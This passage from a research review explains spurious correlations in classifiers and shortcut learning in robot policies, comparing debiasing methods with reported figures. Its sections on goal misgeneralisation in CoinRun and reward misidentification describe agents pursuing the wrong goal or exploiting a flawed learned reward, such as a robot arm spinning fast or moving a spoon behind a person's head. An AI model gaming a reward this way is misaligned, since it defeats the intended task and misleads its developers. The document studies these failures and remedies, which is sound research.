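But if the first model followed shape, it would misclassify 100 images, and the background would give the right label for 95 of them. If each of those 100 images counted nine times, shape would give the right label for half of the reweighted data and the background for 95%, so the second model would learn the background. The procedure moves the second model away from whichever feature the first one used, so it helps only if the developer correctly assumed that this was the spurious feature.

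### Comparing environments

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed a different source of information in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs data from several environments, such as different hospitals. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which extracts features, and a final classifier w. With R_e for the average loss in environment e, the goal is to minimise

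Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w is also the best classifier on top of Φ in each environment separately

Suppose the background predicts the label correctly 95% of the time in one environment and 75% in another, while shape does so 90% of the time in both. The best weight for the background is ln 19 = 2.94 in the first environment and ln 3 = 1.10 in the second. No single classifier can use both weights, so IRM rejects a representation that contains the background. The best weight for shape is ln 9 = 2.20 in both environments, so IRM accepts a representation that contains only shape.

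The condition is hard to enforce exactly, so developers instead penalize the gradient of each R_e with respect to w. This penalty does nothing in a network large enough to fit every training example, because the loss and its gradient are then close to zero in every environment, whatever features the network uses.

IRM can also fail when there are too few environments. Suppose the background and the tint of the photograph are both spurious cues, with independent errors. The background is right 95% of the time in the first environment and 75% in the second, while the tint is right 75% of the time in the first and 95% in the second. IRM would reject either cue alone. But the number of cues that point to "waterbird" has the same relation to the label in both environments. In each, both cues are right in 71% of images, both are wrong in 1%, and they disagree in the rest. A representation that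 contains shape and this count meets IRM's condition and has a lower loss than shape alone, but it would fail in a third environment where both cues usually pointed to the wrong label.

IRM's measured results vary with the group labels available for training. In the *Rank-Constrained Adaptation* experiments, it raised worst-group accuracy on chest X-rays from 41.7% to 71.4% when trained with labels for the patients' race. On a registry of heart patients, without group labels for training, it scored 44.8%, compared with 91.1% for ERM.

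Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had earlier built DomainBed, a common test bed for methods of this kind, and found that carefully implemented ERM did as well as the specialised methods. They also argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose among the models it produces, because tuning on the test environment uses information that a developer would not have. Delzer and Bender note that several later benchmarks also produced mixed results.

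### Retraining only the last layer

Most of these methods assume that a network that relies on the background has failed to learn about the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this assumption in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations, then tested each network on ordinary composite pictures and on birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

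| Training data | Birds on land and water | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network that had never trained on mismatched birds did badly on them, but it classified birds on a grey background almost as well as the network trained only on such pictures. It had evidently learned what the birds look like, either in this training or in pretraining. Its class scores for a composite picture were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. So the network used both cues, but gave the background too much influence in the sum.

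If the problem is only in how the network combines its features, retraining the part that combines them should be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network with ERM.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take held-out examples, with equal numbers from every group.
4. Fit a new last layer to them by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.

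They repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different balanced samples and average the resulting weights. The method needs group labels only for the held-out examples, and fitting the new layer takes minutes.

### Learned but unused features

This result seems to conflict with the extreme simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues found, in which networks completely ignored a photograph when the digit joined to it gave the class. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment without pretraining. The top half of each image showed the spurious feature, a zero or a one. The bottom half showed the core feature, which came from one of three pairs: a seven or a nine, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck.

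When the top half of the image always matched the label in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group, as expected from Shah and colleagues' result. Kirichenko and colleagues then used balanced examples to fit a logistic regression to the activations of the last convolutional layer. The regression separated sevens from nines and coats from dresses with high accuracy, but it was less accurate on cars and trucks. When the top half didn't match the label in as few as 1% of the training images, the regression did nearly as well on cars and trucks as a network trained on the core feature alone.

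Shah and colleagues measured what a network's output depends on, while Kirichenko and colleagues measured what information its activations still contain. A network's activations can distinguish coats from dresses even when its last layer does not use that information.

A network's activations could contain information about the core feature even if the network had learned nothing, since even random layers preserve much of their input. Kirichenko and colleagues compared their results with another baseline and concluded that the networks had learned a real representation of the core feature. They also acknowledge that other researchers have built datasets on which networks suppress a predictive feature. Networks therefore often learn core features but underuse them, with exceptions when the spurious feature is both perfectly predictive and much simpler.

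Retraining the last layer is still subject to the identification limit, because it relies on balanced examples to supply the missing rows of the table. It can also use only features that the network already has. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on Geirhos and colleagues' repainted pictures. The share of its answers that matched shape in the conflict test rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on repainted pictures reached 81%. Both methods lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, from 76.0% to 65.1% with the new last layer and to 60.3% with full training.

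### Gains in the worst group and costs on average

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared the main methods on four standard tasks. In the hair task, gender is the spurious feature. In the sentence-pair task, which uses MNLI, words such as "never" are spurious signs of a contradiction. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy with the groups weighted by their share of the training data.

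| Task | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 86.7% / 93.3% | 91.4% / 93.5% | 92.9% / 94.2% |
| Hair colour | 46.9% / 95.3% | 81.1% / 88.0% | 88.9% / 92.9% | 88.3% / 91.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.9% / 82.8% | 72.6% / 78.6% | 77.7% / 81.4% | 74.7% / 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 69.3% / 91.1% | 69.9% / 88.9% | 70.1% / 87.2% |

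Last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy by 9 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 5. Some loss is expected because the average is weighted by the training proportions, in which the spurious feature usually predicts the correct label. Whether the gain justifies the loss depends on how common the rare groups will be when the model is used.

The methods differed in how much they used group labels. Group DRO used them for all training and validation examples. Last-layer retraining used them for the validation examples, both to fit the last layer and to tune its penalty. JTT used them only to choose settings such as the learning rate, and ERM did not use them.

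Comparisons between papers are less reliable than these within one table. ERM's worst-group accuracy on the toxic comments is 55.6% here, but *Rank-Constrained Adaptation* reports 63.2% in one table and 48.0% in another. Baseline differences of this size are as large as the gains reported for most of the methods.

### When the rare groups are tiny

Even the rare groups in the standard tasks usually have dozens or hundreds of labelled examples. Delzer and Bender tested the methods with far fewer. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, with a spurious feature that matched the label in 98% of one or both classes. Each rare group had eight training and two validation images. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on each dataset with ERM, then applied every method to the same trained network.

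Three of their methods use techniques for explaining a network's decisions. Two of these find the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the spurious feature. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC trains the network to be insensitive to it. The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), edits images:

1. A generative model changes an image slightly until the classifier changes its answer.
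2. A teacher, normally a human expert, judges whether the true class has changed.
3. If it has not, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.

For example, if making a watermark bolder changes the model's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", the new training set will include an image of someone who is not smiling with a bold watermark. Each edit is an intervention, and the teacher supplies the correct label for the result. CFKD can therefore work even when the original data has no examples from the rare groups, while Group DRO and last-layer retraining cannot.

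The table averages Delzer and Bender's results over their nine datasets, for methods that had correct group labels where they needed them.

| Method | Mean accuracy over the groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, uncorrected | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

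CFKD did best, but it had an unusual advantage. Its teacher was not a human expert but a network trained on unbiased data, which the other methods never had. Delzer and Bender had also worked on CFKD before. On one version of a dataset of tissue slides, however, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

Last-layer retraining's low average in the table is mainly evidence that the method needs enough fresh examples. To keep the data the same for every method, Delzer and Bender fitted the new layer to 32 images that the network had already trained on, instead of to held-out ones. The network usually classified all 32 correctly from the start, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. On the one dataset with 93 images per group, which the network had not fitted perfectly, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, more than any other method.

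The tiny validation groups caused problems for nearly every method. With two images in a group, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a model that is right half the time gets both right in a quarter of cases. A search over many settings will therefore find some that look perfect by luck. Methods with many settings to tune were affected most, and RR-ClArC especially varied widely between similar runs.

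Delzer and Bender also tried to produce the group labels automatically, by clustering heat maps of the pixels the network relied on. This worked well when the spurious feature was a bright or dark background. It produced no usable labels for gender in the hair task. On one watermark task, only 20% of the images it placed in one of the rare groups belonged there.

### Choosing a model without group labels

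JTT trains without group labels but uses them to choose its settings, and *Rank-Constrained Adaptation* shows how much it depends on them. The paper removes the group labels from the validation data as well and selects models by accuracy on the worst class instead. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the paper's proposed low-rank correction in the last column.

| Task | ERM, no group labels | JTT, no group labels | JTT, labelled validation data | Low-rank correction, no group labels |
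|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 71.2% | 86.7% | 90.1% |
| Hair colour | 57.6% | 48.3% | 81.1% | 82.8% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 65.1% | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Toxic comments | 63.2% | 51.0% | 69.3% | 71.6% |

Without group labels, JTT did worse than ERM on three of the four tasks. The JTT results with labels come from earlier work, while the researchers produced the results without labels themselves, so part of the difference between the two may have causes other than the labels.

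The low-rank correction starts from the same assumption as JTT, that the first model's errors show where it relies on the wrong feature, but it uses them more cautiously:

1. Train a network with ERM on 80% of the training data. For each remaining example, record the probability p that the network gives to the correct label.
2. Weight each of these examples in proportion to e^(γ(1 − p)). With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9.
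3. Find the k directions in the network's final activations along which the weighted examples vary most.
4. Learn a correction to the class scores that can use only those k directions.

Restricting the correction to a few directions helped on Waterbirds. When the researchers let it change the whole last layer, worst-group accuracy was 82.0% instead of 90.1%, and varied much more between runs. The correction did not lower average accuracy on any of the four tasks in the table. On chest X-rays, however, it lowered average accuracy from 88.6% to 79.6% while raising worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.3%.

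These results are promising, but they come from the paper that introduced the method, and the method still depends on a prior. A network can have low confidence in an image's assigned label because the label is wrong or the picture is blurred, as well as because the background is misleading. The correction also cannot add a feature that the network's activations lack.

### Modelling the whole input

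Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, changed what the model learns to predict. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of a label given an input, p(y | x). A generative classifier estimates how probable the input is given each label, p(x | y), and chooses the label with the largest p(x | y) · p(y). Even if the background of a bird photo is enough to predict the label, the model can't predict the bird's pixels from the background alone, so training continues to reward learning about the bird.

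For text, Li and colleagues put a marker for the class at the start of each comment and trained a language model to predict the words. To classify a new comment, they tried each marker and chose the one that made the words most probable. For images, they added noise to a picture, used a diffusion model to predict the noise given each label, and chose the label with the smallest error.

They used no group labels, even to choose models, and trained every model from scratch. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 32.2% with ERM to 79.4%, and average accuracy rose from 88.8% to 96.8%. Accuracy on tissue slides from a new hospital rose from 78.3% to 90.8%. On the toxic comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% to 61.4%, but average accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

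The Waterbirds gain looks smaller when compared with the results of pretrained networks. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, ERM with ImageNet pretraining scored 74.9% and last-layer retraining scored 92.9%. Pretraining may therefore be a strong remedy by itself on Waterbirds, perhaps because ImageNet contains many birds. It seems to do little for the hair task, where ERM scored 50.5% from scratch and 46.9% with pretraining. These comparisons are rough because the studies also differed in other ways.

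Li and colleagues checked whether learning to predict text gives a model better features. They trained a model of the same design to predict the words first and the label last. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, about the same as the 35.7% for a model trained to predict only the label, so the benefit came from predicting the words given the label.

The approach should work when the core feature varies little within each class, as a simple linear case shows. Linear discriminant analysis, a generative classifier, models each class as a bell-shaped distribution and weights independent features by the distance between the class averages divided by the variance. Suppose the core feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with standard deviation 0.15, and the spurious feature is exactly +1 or −1 and matches the class 90% of the time. With plenty of data, the spurious weight is only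 5% of the core weight. If the core feature's standard deviation is 0.6 instead, the spurious weight rises to 80% of the core weight, and the classifier correctly labels only 63% of the examples where the spurious feature doesn't match the class.

Li and colleagues found the same dependence in their own simulations, which used small samples and many noise inputs. The generative classifier did much better than logistic regression on the rare group when the core feature varied little, and worse when it varied a lot. Its prior is that the core feature is the most consistent one. The method is also slow to use, because it has to evaluate every possible label, and a diffusion model needs many passes for each.

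### Removing fragile features can strengthen spurious ones

Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training, which addresses a different weakness, can increase a model's reliance on backgrounds. The earlier example of a fragile feature, the sum of 10,000 faint pixel differences, shows how this can happen.

Suppose the sum is a core feature, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. Standard training combines the two, and the best combination correctly classifies 99.7% of birds on matching backgrounds and 90% of those on mismatched ones.

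An attacker who can change every pixel by up to 0.05 can reverse the sum but not the background. The classifier with the lowest loss under attack therefore gives the sum no weight and classifies by the background. On unmodified photographs, its average accuracy falls only from 99.2% to 95%, but its accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background falls from 90% to zero.

Adding a robust core feature would not necessarily prevent this. If the bird's outline is right 90% of the time, as in the original example, the background still outweighs it. Real photographs contain many core features, some both robust and accurate, so the loss may be less complete. The loss also depends on the correlation in the training data. If the developer balanced the groups before adversarial training, the background would not predict the label, and the classifier would rely on the outline and score 90% in every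 group.

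## Why do policies trained on demonstrations or rewards respond to the wrong cue?

A policy, the function that a robot or game-playing program uses to choose its actions, can learn in training to rely on a spurious feature for the same reasons as an image classifier. But unlike a classifier's answers, a policy's actions affect its next input. For example, if the policy steers left, the next camera image shows the road from further left. The policy's actions can therefore produce the cue that misleads it.

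### Behavioural cloning and compounding error

The simplest way to train a policy is behavioural cloning. A developer records an expert doing a task and trains a network by supervised learning to predict the expert's action from each observation. Held-out recordings can test the network's predictions, but they contain only situations that the expert got into.

Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake on 1% of the steps in the demonstrations, and its first mistake in a run puts it in an unfamiliar situation where it acts wrongly until the run ends. Over 100 steps, it will get about 37 wrong on average, compared with 1 if it recovered immediately from each mistake. This effect is called compounding error. The example is a bad case, since many policies can recover from small mistakes. A common remedy, DAgger, runs the policy, asks the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and adds the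 answers to the training data.

Compounding error and spurious features can each cause a policy to fail without the other. A policy that steers only by the lane markings can still drift until they are out of view. In a robot experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a spurious feature caused failure without compounding error. The robot had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but each usually occurred in front of a particular background colour.

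The policy succeeded only 44% of the time in front of the white background, which had appeared mostly with horizontal pulls in the demonstrations. It often failed because it pulled horizontally when there was a book on top, and a single wrong choice was enough to make that book fall. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised success to 84%.

### Causal misidentification

A policy's past actions often leave visible traces, which can become spurious features. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imagined driving networks trained on the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same image with the dashboard covered.

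Both networks had a low training loss. The first can predict most of the driver's braking from the light, but on the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, and the network does not brake until the light is on. The second has to use the pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification. The policy fails because it mistakes a correlated cue for the cause of the expert's actions. In the recordings, the driver's previous action and situation influence both the brake light and the driver's next action, so the light is correlated with that action. When the policy drives, its own actions control the light, so the correlation no longer helps, but the pedestrian is still a good reason to brake.

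This explains why more input can make a policy worse. The policy's accuracy on held-out recordings can still rise, because they contain the same correlation as the training data. Extra inputs can also cause overfitting, but that normally lowers held-out accuracy.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested whether seeing the previous action harms policies trained on demonstrations, using two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. In one version of each task, the policy also received the previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. In the other version, random noise replaced that input in the control tasks, and the game images had no number. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. Policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those that didn't, or never did as well. In Pong, they predicted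 the expert's actions better on held-out data but earned less reward.

De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which another team trained driving policies by imitation, with and without the car's past positions as input.

| Input | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.9 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
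| Without past positions | 0.989 | 269.0 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The collision figures have wide margins (±5.72 and ±2.55), so they are weak evidence on their own, but the policy with less input did better on all three driving measures. This result is consistent with causal misidentification, but the experiment does not identify which cue the policy used.

### Finding the right inputs by experiment

Suppose an observation consists of n separate variables, and each either influences the expert's action or doesn't. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of influences, more than a billion for 30 variables, so training a separate policy for each is impractical. De Haan and colleagues' remedy covers all of them with one network:

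1. Hide a random set of variables in each training example, and tell the network which ones are hidden. The network learns a policy for every set.
2. Choose a set, run its policy in the environment, and record the total reward.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the reward from which variables the policy used.
4. Use that model to choose the next set, and repeat.

In a second version, an expert labels the situations where the policies disagree most, and each set's score depends on how well its policy matches those labels.

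On the two control tasks, running policies for tens of episodes brought performance close to that of policies without the extra input. The expert version also helped on these tasks and required asking the expert far fewer questions than DAgger, but it did not work on the Atari games.

The method needs inputs that separate the causes from the other variables. For images, the researchers first trained another network to represent each picture as 30 or 50 numbers. When they deliberately mixed the variables of one control task, the reward fell from −137 to −145 in the first version and from −140 to −165 in the second. The method also needs either an expert who can answer questions or an environment where it is safe to run bad policies.

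### The copycat problem

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argue that in many cases of causal misidentification, the policy relies on the expert's previous action. Developers may give a driving policy several past frames because a single image does not show how fast the car is moving. But two successive frames can also reveal whether the driver was braking, so the policy can predict the next action well by repeating the last one. Wen and colleagues expect this when the expert's actions change slowly and are easy to recover from the past frames.

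Suppose a driver brakes half the time, accelerates the other half, and repeats the previous action in 95% of steps. In 1,000 recorded steps, a policy that copies the previous action is right 950 times, while one that judges by the traffic light and the road might be right 900 times. These are the figures from the bird example, so if the two cues' errors are again independent, the most accurate predictor always follows the previous action. Its 50 mistakes all occur at steps where the driver switches between braking and accelerating.

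These mistakes seem harmless when the policy is tested on recordings. If it misses the driver's change from braking to accelerating, the next frames show the driver accelerating, and copying the previous action is correct again. On the road, the previous action is the policy's own, so a car that starts at rest with the brake on will brake at every step and never move, even though the policy scored 95% offline.

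The outcome also depends on how the policy turns its estimates into actions. When the light is green and the previous action was braking, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of braking. A policy that chose actions at random according to these odds would start moving after three or four steps on average, but it would brake without reason about once every 27 steps while driving.

Wen and colleagues tested whether trained policies copy previous actions. They gave each policy two successive observations in six simulated robot tasks, then trained another network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions. The cloned policies were easier to predict than the experts in every task. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward, the prediction error for the cloned policy was about an eighth of that for the expert. Some cloned policies for a running robot never started moving.

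Past observations still helped when velocities were hidden from the policies. Adding one raised the average reward in five of the six tasks, although some of the gains were small. For the running robot, the average reward rose from −38 to 820, compared with 1,336 for the expert. Copying can therefore reduce the benefit of past observations without eliminating it.

### Making copying harder

Wen and colleagues' remedy trains a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal representation, and trains the representation to make this difficult. Removing everything about the previous action would also remove much of what predicts the next one, because the two are usually similar. So the second network also receives the next action, and the representation has to lose only the information about the previous action that the next action does not provide. A further penalty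 limits how much information the representation carries.

The full method raised the reward in Hopper from 293 with ordinary cloning to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. In a humanoid task, the reward rose only from 565 to 671, compared with 4,963 for the expert. Without the information penalty, the method earned 683 in Hopper, more than twice the reward of ordinary cloning, although its error in predicting the expert's next action was about ten times as large. A developer who chose between those two policies by their error on recordings would have picked the one that earned less reward.

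The method helped little when the inputs were images. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, therefore trained one network to predict only the change from the previous action to the next. The previous action alone is of little use for predicting this change. A second network chooses the action from the first network's features and the current image, but its training cannot alter the first network.

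They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with demonstrations in which the action barely changed in 68.8% of steps. The table gives the average number of successful trips in dense traffic.

| Method | Training town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 13.1 | 2.0 |
| Past images too | 34.1 | 15.3 |
| Past images, randomly dropped in training | 35.6 | 11.3 |
| Wen and colleagues' method | 31.2 | 8.3 |
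| DAgger, with 150,000 expert labels | 42.7 | 12.0 |
| More weight on steps where the action changes | 41.9 | 16.3 |
| Predicting the change in action | 52.0 | 25.7 |

Chuang and colleagues also tested for copying. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy did not stop it, then replaced the past images with copies of the current one, so that the car seemed to have been standing still. The ordinary policy with past images now stopped in 40.9% of cases, while their policy stopped in 16.2%. Some of these stops might be a response to the unusual input, but the difference suggests that their method reduced copying.

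*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) tested planners on destinations that the car's past motion does not reveal. Zhou, Shi and Li took 3,888 real driving scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset and added destinations that the car could reach by turning, changing lanes or going straight, which gave about 9,096 scenarios. The table compares a planner trained only by imitation with one that adds reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by rewarding good results.

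| Planner and scenarios | Reached destination | Collided | Left the road | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, original destinations | 51.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| Imitation, varied destinations | 20.6% | 13.8% | 4.3% | 61.3% |
| Imitation, using the predicted path nearest the destination | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, varied destinations | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

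The fall from 51.0% to 20.6% overstates the effect of copying. The imitation planner predicts likely paths from the map and recent motion, and in the first two rows it follows the most likely path regardless of the destination. The third row is a fairer test, but some of the new destinations may be harder to reach. Reinforcement learning got most of the stuck cars moving, but it also led to more collisions and many more cars leaving the road.

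### Past observations in newer robot policies

*BPP* (2026) reports that most high-performing robot policies still use only the current observation, because adding past observations often hurts performance. It adds that a long history can contain irrelevant patterns other than the previous action. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) reproduces the main symptom in a small experiment, where policies with a history fit the demonstrations better but can perform worse. As a possible cause besides copying the previous action, it suggests that a policy with more inputs has more ways to encounter something unfamiliar.

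Other recent results are more favourable. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that several ways of training with long histories worked without special adjustment in all but one of its tasks. The exception was a simulated pushing task with few visual details, and the paper only tentatively attributes the failure to causal confusion. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) says that nobody has yet rigorously established how much causal confusion affects diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise.

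Chuang and colleagues' test could help separate the two explanations. If a policy copies the motion in its history, a false history should shift its actions towards the motion shown. If the policy errs only because the history is unfamiliar, we have no reason to expect errors in that direction.

### The coin at the end of the level

Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the results of its own actions, so it avoids the mismatch between an expert's recordings and the policy's own behaviour. But it cannot separate two cues that always lead to the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. The original design, described in *Quantifying Generalization in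 Reinforcement Learning* (2018), always puts the coin at the far right.

The trained agent completed new levels of this kind well. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided enemies and obstacles, so it had kept its skills but used them to reach the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They argue that goal misgeneralisation could be more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skills to cause very bad outcomes.

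"Goal" here describes behaviour, and the same behaviour can fit more than one goal. The agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "move right" better. The critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different spurious features.

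An agent can also hit the coin by accident on its way to the right. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports a later experiment in which a standard agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard agent might have done better only because it avoided hazards better, so a success rate near 60% is little evidence that it was pursuing the coin.

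Varying the coin's position in training greatly reduced the problem, even when only 2% of levels had randomly placed coins. If an agent that always ran right hit about 55% of those coins by accident, it would miss the coin in only about 0.9% of all training levels, so a small loss of reward was enough to change what the agent learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained only with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could also find coins elsewhere.

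How much the training environments must vary before an agent stops relying on the wrong cue depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues used a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, and they enlarged the area where the cheese could appear during training. The agent kept using the corner as a cue until that area was quite large.

They also found agents that followed cues other than position. They trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, though either choice was consistent with the training reward. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. It trained where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chests, although it did not need them all.

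### Causal confusion in learned rewards

The reward in CoinRun was correct, but developers often cannot write down a reward for the behaviour they want. Instead, they can learn one from comparisons. Someone judges which of two runs is better, and a network learns to give each run a score r. The usual model for the probability that run B is better than run A is

e^(r(B)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

Reinforcement learning can train a policy to maximise a learned score. If that score depends on a spurious feature, the policy can score well and still fail at the intended task. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion.

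In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in three simulated robot tasks. They generated 52,326 comparisons for each task from a known true reward, so they could check both the learned reward and the policy trained on it.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
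|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy a higher score than the policy trained on the true reward, so the fault was in the learned reward, not the optimisation.

In the feeding task, the learned reward used the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the person's mouth. This difference matched the true distance on most of the training data because the spoon usually approached the mouth from the front. But it keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the reward function rewarded the robot for moving the spoon behind the person's head.

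In the reaching task, the arm learned to spin very fast because speed was slightly correlated with reward in the data. Even a weak cue can dominate the learned score if the policy can make it very large. Suppose the score is 0.01 times the speed, minus the distance to the target. If speeds in the data stay below 10, speed adds at most 0.1 and rarely changes which behavior scores higher. But a policy that spins at a speed of 1,000 gains 10 points, which can outweigh the penalty for never reaching the target.

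Removing irrelevant inputs such as speed greatly improved the reaching policy but did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the position difference that the task depends on. Accuracy on held-out comparisons also poorly predicted how well the policy would perform. When the comparisons contained noise, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data. The researchers also tried penalising the policy for moving away from the training data, but their version of the penalty made performance worse.

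## What shortcuts do general-purpose robot policies learn from pooled datasets?

Most of the policies in the previous section learned a single task from data collected for that task. Many developers now train one policy for many tasks, usually a vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the spoon on the towel", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it on robot demonstrations by behavioural cloning.

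Demonstrations are slow to record, so laboratories pool them. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a project involving 21 institutions, introduced a dataset of more than a million recorded runs from 22 kinds of robot. Different laboratories recorded its many sub-datasets, using their own tasks, rooms and cameras. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that this structure encourages policies to rely on spurious features, and that this is a main reason they generalise poorly.

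### The spoon and the coke can

When Xing and colleagues told policies to put a spoon on a towel, the policies reached for a Coke can. The spoon task comes from one sub-dataset and the can from another, with a different robot and room. The test put the scene and the instruction in conflict, and the policies chose the object based on the scene, though they could still move towards an object and try to grasp it. The CoinRun agents failed in a similar way.

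The test took place in SIMPLER, a simulator with copies of two real robot set-ups. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) found that results in SIMPLER correlated strongly with results on real robots, including when the surroundings changed. SIMPLER is therefore a reasonable place to compare policies, but a real robot might not reach for the same wrong object, so the experiments on a real arm described below also matter.

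### Measuring the fragmentation

Xing and colleagues measured two properties of the pool. Diversity is how much the examples within a sub-dataset differ from one another, and disparity is how much the sub-datasets differ from each other. Both measures use a similarity score for pairs of examples,

e^(−t·d²)

where d is the distance between the examples' features and t sets how close two examples must be to count as similar. At a distance of 0.5, for instance, the score is 0.61 if t is 2 but only 0.08 if t is 10. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison for different values of t. They compared the robot data with ten collections of images, some with text, including ImageNet. They concluded that the robot data has little diversity within its sub-datasets and is severely fragmented.

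A simpler count supports this. Of the 182,158 tasks in the pool, only 165 occur in more than one sub-dataset, and 3.7% of the pairs of sub-datasets share any task. Most sub-datasets have fewer than ten tasks, so a few large ones must contain nearly all the tasks. The count may miss some overlap if it treats two wordings of the same task as different tasks.

Fragmentation also occurs inside sub-datasets, but it is not always harmful. In the Language Table sub-dataset, the lighting changed only occasionally and in ways unrelated to the task. In Berkeley AutoLab UR5, people moving around the laboratory changed the background, and some of these changes coincided with changes of task. CMU Stretch consists of separate scenes with their own tasks, so the scene is a strong cue to the task.

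### How pooling creates a correlation

Two features can be unrelated in every sub-dataset and still be correlated in the pool. Suppose laboratory A films from the left and always puts the object near the robot, while laboratory B films from the right and always puts it far away. Neither the viewpoint nor the object's position varies within a laboratory's data, so the two are unrelated there, but in the pooled data the viewpoint predicts the position perfectly. The hospital where an X-ray was taken became a cue for pneumonia in the same way in Zech and colleagues' data.

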